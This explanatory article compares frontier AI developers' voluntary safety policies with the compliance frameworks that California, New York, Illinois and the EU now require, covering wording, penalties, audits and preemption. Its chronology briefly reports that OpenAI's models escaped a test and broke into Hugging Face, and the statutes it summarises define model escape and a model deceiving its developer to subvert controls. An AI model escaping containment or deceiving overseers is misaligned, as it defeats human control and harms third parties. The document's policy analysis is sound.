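# Legal Compliance Frameworks and Voluntary Safety Policies at Frontier AI Developers

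## Voluntary safety policies and the laws that followed them

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents describing how they test those models for dangerous abilities and what protections they apply when they find any. The first of these documents, from 2023, were voluntary, and each company chose whether to write one, what to promise in it and when to change it. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require the largest developers to publish such a document and follow it, and the European Union expects a similar one from companies that sign its code of practice for AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI responded by writing a second document to comply with the law while keeping the first as company policy.

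A voluntary policy is a safety policy that a developer publishes and revises by choice. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework (PF). A compliance framework is a document that a developer publishes to meet a legal duty to describe how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic's is the Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) and OpenAI's is the Frontier Governance Framework (FGF). Readers can't reliably tell the two kinds apart by title. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, includes a Microsoft policy that was titled "Frontier Governance Framework" before OpenAI used the name.

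### How an if-then commitment works

Most voluntary policies center on a conditional promise. The company names in advance an ability that would make a model dangerous and the protection it will put in place if a model turns out to have it. Anthropic (2026), introducing the third version of its policy, calls such promises "conditional, or if-then, commitments" and uses biology as its example.

The 2025 version of the RSP required a package of safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic labels this package ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). One part guards against misuse, mainly through classifiers, which are automated filters that check what users type and what the model writes and block dangerous material. The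 other part guards against theft of the model weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run the model without the company's controls. Anthropic switched these safeguards on for the relevant models in May 2025.

The conditional form lets a company keep releasing current models while committing to stricter measures for risks that do not exist yet. In practice, it has been hard to tell whether a model poses those risks. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, yet those tests are not enough to show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. In doubtful cases the company applied the stricter measures as a precaution.

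OpenAI's policy has two main thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI first placed a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity on September 1, 2026, in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI says that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the evaluations and judged the result, as is normal under a voluntary policy. This arrangement explains much of the later interest in legislation.

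### The first policies and the Seoul commitments

METR proposed voluntary safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), that September. In the original RSP, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. OpenAI (2023) followed on December 18 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which it called "a living document". Google DeepMind also adopted a broadly similar framework.

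Anthropic hoped other companies would adopt similar policies and compete to have better safeguards, which it calls a race to the top. It also hoped the policies would either become an industry standard or shape legislation. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge to publish protocols of this kind, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published policy: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

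These twelve documents differed considerably despite their shared origin. All of them described protections for deployed models and provided for updating the policy over time, and eleven dealt with the security of model weights. Only nine set capability thresholds. Nine stated conditions for halting a planned deployment, and eight stated conditions for halting development. NVIDIA and Cohere focused more on risks in particular fields of use than on catastrophe.

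### From voluntary practice to legal duty

California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, on the second attempt. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. Critics had objected to its new liability for harm caused by AI, its requirement that developers be able to shut their models down, and its identity checks on cloud computing customers (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). Newsom then commissioned a report from a group of experts. They found that many companies had published safety frameworks with thresholds meant to trigger action, but, according to a summary on Mondaq, they also found "systemic opacity in key areas". In July 2025, state senator Scott Wiener amended the pending SB 53 to reflect the group's recommendations. Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes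 the amended bill as a disclosure requirement for the largest AI companies.

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law that September. Legislators explained their reasoning in the Act's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). They found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public, so reporting had to become mandatory and standardised. The central duty is to write, implement, comply with and publish a "frontier AI framework", the Act's term for a document setting out how a developer assesses, manages and mitigates catastrophic risk.

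The statute gives three other terms exact meanings:

- A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning.
- A large frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model, or begun to, and that had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, together with its affiliates. The duty to publish a framework falls only on these companies.
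- Catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. The list covers expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and certain serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

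*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that a company can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and that signatories must then give the EU's AI Office a framework, which the code calls a Safety and Security Framework. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require large developers to implement, publish and adhere to frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act closely resembles the other two state laws but is the first to require third-party audits, according to another firm, DLA Piper (2026).

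Supporters of this kind of law argue mainly from uncertainty. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes a dilemma in which early rules may entrench bad policy while late ones may leave the public exposed. It proposes letting companies design their own risk management, requiring them to disclose it, and giving public bodies the means to check it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank with a generally free-market outlook, similarly argues that regulation should start with mandated transparency when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Although the US federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus forming around published safety frameworks.

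### One document or two

SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework by what it does, so as the text reads, a developer whose existing policy covered the required topics could have published that policy as its framework. However, Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that the law lets a company choose its standards and methods but requires it to follow them once it has written them down. The commitments in an ambitious voluntary policy would therefore have become legal obligations. A company can avoid this by writing a separate framework, but it must then keep two descriptions of the same safety work consistent.

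Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic decided to keep its legal compliance framework and its voluntary safety policy in separate documents. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) assigns compliance with SB 53 and other regulation to the FCF. The RSP remains voluntary and sets out what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, including where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that Anthropic wants to keep the RSP focused on its most central measures rather than expand it to cover every obligation. The RSP also uses "catastrophic" differently from the FCF, to refer to the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic leaves the statutory figures of 50 people and $1 billion to its compliance documents.

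OpenAI (2026) calls its Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, including internal practices that exceed legal requirements. It presents the FGF as applying the relevant parts of that framework to particular regulatory duties.

There is some tension in Anthropic's account. When it published the FCF, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon their transparency commitments as models improved or competition grew. But the law's duty to publish and justify material changes applies to the frontier AI framework, which for Anthropic is the FCF. Two months after publishing the FCF, Anthropic completely rewrote the RSP. It did so openly and voluntarily explained the changes at length. Anthropic also does not always keep the two documents separate. On its Transparency Hub, a page about its voluntary commitments, it describes the FCF alongside the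 RSP and links both to the Seoul commitments.

### Chronology

- September 29, 2025: SB 53 becomes law in California.
- December 19, 2025: Anthropic publishes the FCF.
- January 1, 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- February 24, 2026: Anthropic releases RSP 3.0.
- March 27, 2026: Governor Kathy Hochul signs the final version of New York's RAISE Act. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that it moved closer to California's law, including in some key definitions.
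- May 28, 2026: OpenAI publishes the FGF, almost five months after SB 53 took effect.
- July 6, 2026: Governor JB Pritzker signs the Illinois law.
- July 8, 2026: RSP 3.4 takes effect. METR lists it as the current version in its index of company policies.
- August 18, 2026: Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI is revising the Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.
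- August 24, 2026: OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The request followed an incident in which OpenAI's own models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
- September 1, 2026: OpenAI designates Astra as Critical under the Preparedness Framework.

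New York's law and most provisions of the Illinois law take effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the Illinois law's framework and audit duties take effect separately, in a second phase.

### Binding force, revision and visibility

When a company divides its safety commitments between a legal compliance framework and a voluntary policy, people outside the company need to know what difference it makes which document a commitment appears in.

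SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its frontier AI framework, so promises in that document are legally binding. The legal status of a promise that appears only in the RSP or the Preparedness Framework is less clear, because the statute also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and that ban is not limited to any one document.

They also need to know what the company can revise freely, because revisions can be frequent. Anthropic's page of RSP versions and the policy's changelog show nine versions since 2023, five of them from between February and July 2026. If a developer makes a "material modification" to its frontier AI framework, SB 53 requires it to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

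Under a voluntary policy, a developer can disclose more to the public than SB 53 requires. The law requires a transparency report with each new frontier model, which developers may publish as part of a system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a release. It permits redactions, and some assessments go confidentially to a state agency, the Office of Emergency Services. Under its current RSP, Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. These reports, which have some redactions, explain how dangerous Anthropic believes its models are and why it considers the remaining risk justified.

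## How California law makes a company's own text binding

SB 53 requires each large developer to write its own rules for catastrophic risk, publish them and follow them, and it allows the state to sue a developer that breaks them. The operative part of the Act fills seven sections of California's Business and Professions Code, numbered 22757.10 to 22757.16. These sections contain almost no safety rules of their own, and none names a test that a developer must run or a safeguard that it must have in place at release.

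### What a framework has to cover

The Act, in AGORA's copy, defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Because the protocols must be organizational as well as technical, they cover decisions about people, such as who signs off on a release, as well as tests and filters. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people could find in much the same form somewhere other than an AI model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model made no material contribution. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. A developer may write about wider dangers in its framework, but the Act does not require it to.

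The central duty is in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that applies to its frontier models. A company that tests carefully but never writes its procedures down breaks this rule, as does one that publishes good procedures but gives nobody the job of carrying them out. The words "comply with" also require the company's conduct to match the framework it has published.

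The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

1. Working national standards, international standards and agreed industry practice into the framework.
2. Defining the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and checking whether a model has reached them. The company may use several tiers.
3. Applying protections in light of those checks.
4. Reviewing the assessments and the protections when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company.
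5. Using third parties to assess the risks and to judge whether the protections work.
6. Revisiting and updating the framework, including what prompts a change and how the company decides that an altered model differs enough from the old one to need a new transparency report.
7. Protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering, whether by outsiders or by its own staff.
8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents.
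9. Setting up internal governance to make sure that people carry out all of the above.
10. Managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

"Critical safety incident" has a narrow definition. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and death or injury resulting from loss of control over a model or theft of its weights. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

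Most of the ten items are headings under which the company supplies the content. The thresholds are those "used by the large frontier developer", so the company decides how capable a model must be before it needs special treatment. The Act requires the company to describe its protections but sets no minimum for them. It does not stop a company from releasing a model that has crossed one of the company's own thresholds unless the company's framework forbids the release. A developer could probably satisfy the item on third parties by writing that it brings in outside testers for biological risks and relies on its own staff for other risks.

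Legislators seem to have intended this. They wrote in the Act's findings that they wanted more transparency and that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but they did not impose a duty of care.

The law itself requires a developer to address all ten matters in its framework and to review the framework at least once a year. The transparency report for each new model must also summarise the catastrophic risk assessments the company ran under its framework, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps the company took to fulfil the framework. An investigator can therefore compare what the company promised to do before every release with what it says it did before a particular one.

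### From a broken promise to a penalty

Under Section 22757.15, a large frontier developer is liable for a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a document that meets the Act's requirements, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails "to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The last of these provisions makes the company's own text legally binding. The Attorney General enforces the penalty by bringing a civil action, and the amount depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation.

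The Attorney General does not have to show that the breach hurt anyone, and the section does not mention intent. The Act's protection for reasonable statements made in good faith applies only to the ban on false statements. A company that honestly tried to follow its framework and failed has no similar defence, although a court would presumably consider its efforts when weighing severity.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, cannot. Neither can customers, competitors or people injured in an incident, though the Act does not change their rights under other laws. If the Attorney General decides not to act, a company that breaks a promise in its framework faces no consequence under SB 53 itself.

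The Attorney General also has to find out about the breach, and much of what a framework governs happens out of public view. SB 53 partly addresses this by protecting employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against these employees for telling the Attorney General about a violation, including a broken framework promise. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports and send monthly updates to anyone who makes one. If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that the report contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

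The penalties are small for companies of this size. The framework duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of the company's revenue for the previous year. Penalties for several violations would add up, but the Act does not specify how to count violations. A company that promised to test every model and released three without testing has arguably committed three violations. If it neglected a promise about the security of its model weights for a year, a court could count one violation or many. For a first offender, a public judgment that it broke its own safety rules would probably be more serious than the penalty.

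Legislators lowered the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million before passing it. This reduced the possible fine for a violation without changing what counts as one. California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of SB 53, names three advocacy groups as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The Assembly's amendments of September 5, 2025 gave the bill its current title and added the requirement that large frontier developers publish safety frameworks. The Senate accepted the Assembly's version on September 13 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

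### The same promise in two wordings

Suppose a company's framework contains a single sentence about testing, either "We will test before release" or "We may test where appropriate." The table shows how the duty to comply applies to five things the company might then do.

| What the company does | "We will test before release" | "We may test where appropriate" |
|---|---|---|
| Releases a model with no test | Breach | No breach |
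| Releases a model on Monday and tests it on Thursday | Breach | No breach |
| Tests for biological risks and skips cyberattacks | Arguable, depending on what "test" covers | No breach |
| Uses an untested model inside the company | Arguable, depending on what "release" covers | No breach |
| Tests a model, finds a serious danger and releases it anyway | No breach | No breach |

If a company writes that it "will" test a model before release, the Attorney General needs to show only that the company has no record of a test from before the release date, which the transparency report gives. If it writes that it "may" test "where appropriate", no date or record could establish a breach, because the wording permits testing without requiring it and lets the company judge when testing is appropriate.

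Even a firm commitment to test a model does not restrict what the company does with the results. A company could learn from a test that its model could help someone build a weapon, release the model the next day, and still have kept its commitment. To make release depend on the result, the framework needs another sentence, such as "If a model crosses this threshold, we will not release it until these safeguards are in place." Voluntary policies often use this if-then form. When the commitment is in a compliance framework, the company can be penalized for releasing the model without the safeguards.

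SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and it excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company's promise to test a model before it "deploys" it therefore probably does not cover use by the company's own engineers. The statute does not define "release," so a court would have to work out its meaning from the rest of the framework.

Actual policy wording often falls between the two extremes. "We will run the tests we consider appropriate" uses the firm word "will" but leaves the choice of tests to the company. The company would break this commitment if it ran no tests and never considered which were appropriate, but a poor choice of tests would be very hard to challenge. "We will test before release unless the model is no more capable than one we have already tested" is a real commitment with an exception, and any dispute would be about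 whether the exception applied and what evidence the company had for relying on it.

Vague text carries its own legal risk because the Act penalises failure to publish a compliant document separately from failure to keep a promise in it. If a framework said only "We may test where appropriate" on the subject, the Attorney General could argue that the company had not described how it assesses its thresholds or how it reviews assessments before deployment. The Act directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which would help that argument. This direction would do little to turn a company's "may" into a "will", since it concerns how courts read the Act, not the company's framework.

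This gives companies an incentive to write cautiously, because every firm commitment creates a way to break the law, while a hedged one on the same topic usually does not. Public disclosure creates some pressure against this. Anyone can read the framework, and a company that ran no assessments under it would have none to summarise in its transparency report. Changing "will" to "may" later would also be conspicuous, because the company must publish a justification for any material change within 30 days. But these pressures mainly affect a company's reputation. A company that keeps most of its many promises is still at greater risk in court than one that promised little and did little.

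### New York's RAISE Act

New York has adopted the same mechanism in its amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the earlier text and replaced it with one that follows California's almost word for word on frameworks. It has the same definitions of a framework, a large frontier developer and catastrophic risk, and the same duty to comply with the published framework.

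California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the ten matters, while New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), the codified section, requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A general statement of philosophy might pass as a description of an approach, but it seems less likely to pass as a detailed account of how the company handles something. A document that says "We may test where appropriate" is therefore more likely to fail to comply in New York.

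The penalties also rise for repeat offenders, from up to $1 million for a first violation to up to $3 million for each later one. New York's Attorney General enforces the framework duty. The RAISE Act gives private parties no right to sue and does not require audits.

New York goes further than California in setting up a regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules. The office may add reporting and publication requirements, and the statute gives sending frameworks to the office as one example. New York's requirements could therefore grow without another vote in the legislature. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement with the office, covering matters such as its owners and contact people, before it develops, deploys or operates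 a frontier model in the state. It must renew the statement at least every two years, pay a share of the office's costs, and pay $1,000 for each day that a required filing is missing.

New York has started preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit on November 17, 2026, and the new office has opened registration for developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). PYMNTS's *New York Bill Would Raise AI Safety Regulations* (2026) reported in October that Senator Andrew Gounardes, who had introduced the amending bill, and another lawmaker were already proposing to add to the state's requirements.

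### Illinois and the independent audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. From January 1, 2028, it requires a large frontier developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework on the same ten matters. The framework must describe, in California's wording, how the developer "approaches" them. The maximum penalties match New York's, only the Attorney General can sue for them, and private parties again have no right of action.

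The important addition is an annual audit by an independent third party. A company must hire an auditor to check its compliance with the Act's framework and transparency duties, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Those duties include following its published framework, so the auditor has to compare the company's conduct with its own text. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the outcome.

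The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company may protect sensitive material by requiring the auditor to read it on the premises or by restricting notes and copies. The audit report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe and explain any material departures, assess internal controls and give the audit's methods. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and an appropriately redacted copy, and send that copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Failing to have an audit done is a violation.

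A yearly outside audit partly solves California's problem of detecting broken promises, but it does not solve the wording problem. The auditor recommends how the company could better ensure compliance with the Act's requirements, but the Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the company's thresholds or safeguards are good enough. A company with a framework full of "may" would be easy to audit and would probably pass.

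### Whether one document can serve all three states

The table sets out the main points of the three laws side by side.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Developer must comply with its published text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Required description of the ten matters | How it "approaches" them | "In detail", how it "handles" them | How it "approaches" them |
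| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | No | At least every two years | At least every year |

A company can meet all three states' content requirements with a single framework if it writes the framework to New York's standard. The ten matters are the same in each state, and a detailed account of how the company handles each one also describes its approach. Writing separate state versions would gain the company little, because it generally sells the same model in all three states and would have to follow the stricter promise in any one version everywhere.

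Lawyers disagree about how uniform the result is. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and in effect a national compliance standard, since developers will operate their models in these states and across the country. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a client briefing from the law firm Skadden, describes the Illinois law as adding to a patchwork. Each description is partly right. The laws barely differ on what a framework must contain and whether it is binding, but their requirements for registration, audits and incident deadlines vary, and a developer has to handle those outside the framework. Illinois also requires the summaries of risk assessments in a machine-readable format.

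If a developer uses one document for all three states, three attorneys general can also enforce the same sentence. Each law penalises a developer for failing to comply with its own framework, and none gives credit for a penalty already imposed elsewhere. From 2028, a company that released an untested model after promising to test it could, as the laws are written, owe up to $3 million across the three states for a first violation and up to $7 million for a later one. These totals are modest for the companies concerned, but they give developers another reason to word their frameworks carefully.

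### Federal preemption

A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. SB 53 expressly does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, and the US Constitution would produce the same result for the New York and Illinois laws. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal government entity.

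No federal measure had displaced any of the three laws by the start of December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on November 29 that the main attempts over the previous year were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute. The executive order of December 11, 2025 told the US attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which Congress would have to enact. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict.

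Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws, and EPIC has told the commission that it lacks the power to preempt them. EPIC strongly opposes the administration's approach, but its claim about the president's authority is well supported, because an instruction to sue a state leaves the state's law in force until a court or Congress acts. Federal pressure may still affect what states do. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a lighter, notice-based law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

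The states have also chosen to let federal standards replace some of their own. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's, and a developer can then follow those instead. New York has a similar option but requires copies of the reports. Illinois allows this for its whole Act if the federal rules also require equivalent independent audits. In California and New York, a developer that used this option would still have to publish and follow its framework.

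A bill in Congress is the measure most likely to change the framework duty. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, June 2026) reported on a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. On November 19 Trahan called instead for "floor preemption," which would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one and displace weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast expects the debate to move to a Democratic House in January 2027 and says it is still unsettled who would decide whether a state law is more protective.

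## The European framework and its public summary

A federal law that displaced the three state laws would leave a developer's European duties in place. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose AI models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm specific to those models' abilities. The European Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025 and says thirteen independent experts drafted it to give companies a practical way to comply.

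The Code's Safety and Security chapter contains the duty to write a framework. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the most advanced group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The chapter's chairs assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

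The Code is voluntary and adds no obligations to those in the Act, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

### What the framework must contain

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out what signatories commit to. Each adopts a "state-of-the-art" Safety and Security Framework, which is a demanding standard because the Code's glossary defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice. The framework describes, at a high level, the company's current and planned measures for assessing and reducing systemic risk. It must also include:

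- the trigger points at which the company will run quick evaluations during a model's life, with reasons for choosing them
- the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including tiers of increasing risk
- the protections that the company would need at each tier
- estimates of when the company expects to have a model above the highest tier its models have already reached
- whether governments and other outsiders influence decisions to develop, release or use a model, and by what process
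- who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk
- how the company updates the framework and approves the new version

California does not require the forecasts. They could give a regulator early notice of a dangerous ability, although a company may express them as broad ranges or probabilities.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what such a document might look like for an imaginary developer. In the November 2025 version, the developer runs quick evaluations each time a model's effective computing power doubles, after each stage of later training, and before more teams get access to the model. The August version includes a sample tier for cyberattacks. A model reaches this tier when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the developer must have security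 that stops most attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the developer must also have identity checks for customers who want its advanced hacking abilities.

METR based the example mainly on the Code, with additions from SB 53 and its own comparison of company policies. It warns that it does not consider the document state of the art, does not believe that it reduces risk to acceptable levels, and does not recommend its contents "absent regulatory requirements". A company that copied the example would therefore, in METR's view, fall short of the Code's central standard. Like companies, METR separates what regulation requires from what it would otherwise recommend.

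### Who receives the full text, and when

Companies give the full framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. A company must notify the Commission when it has, or knows it will have, a model in the most advanced group. It must then finish approving the framework internally within four weeks, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. Within five business days of approval, it must give the AI Office access to the unredacted text. A company that used all the time allowed would deliver its framework about a week before release.

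The same five-day limit applies to updates. Each one must include a changelog with a version number, a date, and an explanation of what changed and why. The company must assess the framework every 12 months after a model goes on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework has become inadequate or that the company is failing to follow it. A serious incident or near miss can provide such grounds, even if it involved a similar model from another company.

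In each assessment, the company must consider whether its measures will still be appropriate over the next 12 months. It must also identify any times it has not followed the framework since the last assessment, explain why, and plan remedies if the problem could recur. SB 53 requires an annual review but not a list of such failures. The Code does not expressly require the company to send this assessment to the AI Office, but it must keep records of its main safety decisions and provide them on request.

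The AI Office can also compare the framework with a separate report on each model. This Model Report explains why the company considers the model's risks acceptable and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company normally provides it by the release date, with only the redactions that national security law requires.

### The public summary and the third text

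The public has a much weaker claim to see the framework. Signatories must publish a summarised version only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove sensitive commercial information and any material whose publication would weaken their protections. The Code sets no deadline for publishing the summary. In practice, the company first decides whether publication is necessary, and the AI Office could challenge that decision.

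The Code also makes an exception for a company whose models are all "similarly safe or safer" compared with models that have already met the Code's conditions. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from insignificant differences, and pose no materially different danger. A frontier company could rarely rely on this exception, because its newest model is usually more capable than any it has assessed before.

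A developer can therefore have three texts about severe risks: a full framework that it shares with the AI Office, a public summary of that framework, and its voluntary policy. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its California framework and the public summary of its EU framework, while its Preparedness Framework is its voluntary policy. California does not allow a company to publish only a summary of its state framework.

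### When the summary and the full text differ

The Code's provisions on frameworks and summaries do not cover what happens if the two texts conflict. The consequences depend on how they differ and on whether the summary also serves as the company's California framework.

Most differences between the full framework and its public summary will be omissions, which the Code allows but which can leave outsiders unable to judge compliance. For example, the Code requires measurable risk tiers for harmful manipulation, but in its public summary OpenAI describes its approach to that risk as exploratory and sets out no tiers for it. The full framework may contain them, but only OpenAI, the AI Office and others with access to the full text can know.

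A contradiction between the two documents is more serious. Suppose a company promises in its full framework that outside experts will test every new model for 20 business days, but says in its public summary only that they "may" test models. Signatories commit to implementing the measures in their framework, so the AI Office could hold the company to the 20 days. If the summary was also the company's SB 53 framework, California's Attorney General could enforce only the weaker public statement.

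If the public summary contains the firm promise but the full framework uses only "may", the AI Office would probably judge adherence by the full framework, though it could object that the company had not published a true summary. In California, the promise would bind the company if it appeared in the company's SB 53 framework, whatever the EU text allowed. If the summary was separate from that framework, the Attorney General might use SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

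The two texts may also differ for a while after an update. The AI Office receives the new framework within five business days, but the Code sets no deadline for updating the summary. California's 30-day deadline for material changes applies only if the summary is also the company's state framework.

### The European and Californian duties compared

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide METR published for AI company staff, compares SB 53 with the Code. The table combines this comparison with the text of the two regimes.

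| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have a framework | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | Signatories with models in the most advanced group, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Size of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | No fixed number of victims or amount of damage |
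| Harmful manipulation | Not a listed risk | Required |
| Cyberattacks | Those a model carries out without meaningful human oversight | Also those it helps people carry out |
| Thresholds | The company describes the ones it uses | Measurable tiers, including at least one the model has not reached |
| Release when the risk is unacceptable | No general prohibition | Company commits not to proceed |
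| Outside testing | The company describes its approach | Generally required for new models |
| Full text goes to | The public, with redactions allowed | The AI Office, unredacted |

Systemic risk is broader than California's catastrophic risk in most respects. It covers harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. When identifying risks, a company must consider examples such as threats to privacy, the environment and democratic processes, as well as concentration of power. Damage that builds up gradually across many users can count, because the harm does not have to occur in a single incident.

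The definition covers only risks that are specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale. Biased answers that much older models also produce would probably not qualify. California's list explicitly names murder, assault, extortion and theft committed by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, while the Code would have to cover such conduct under a broader category, such as loss of control.

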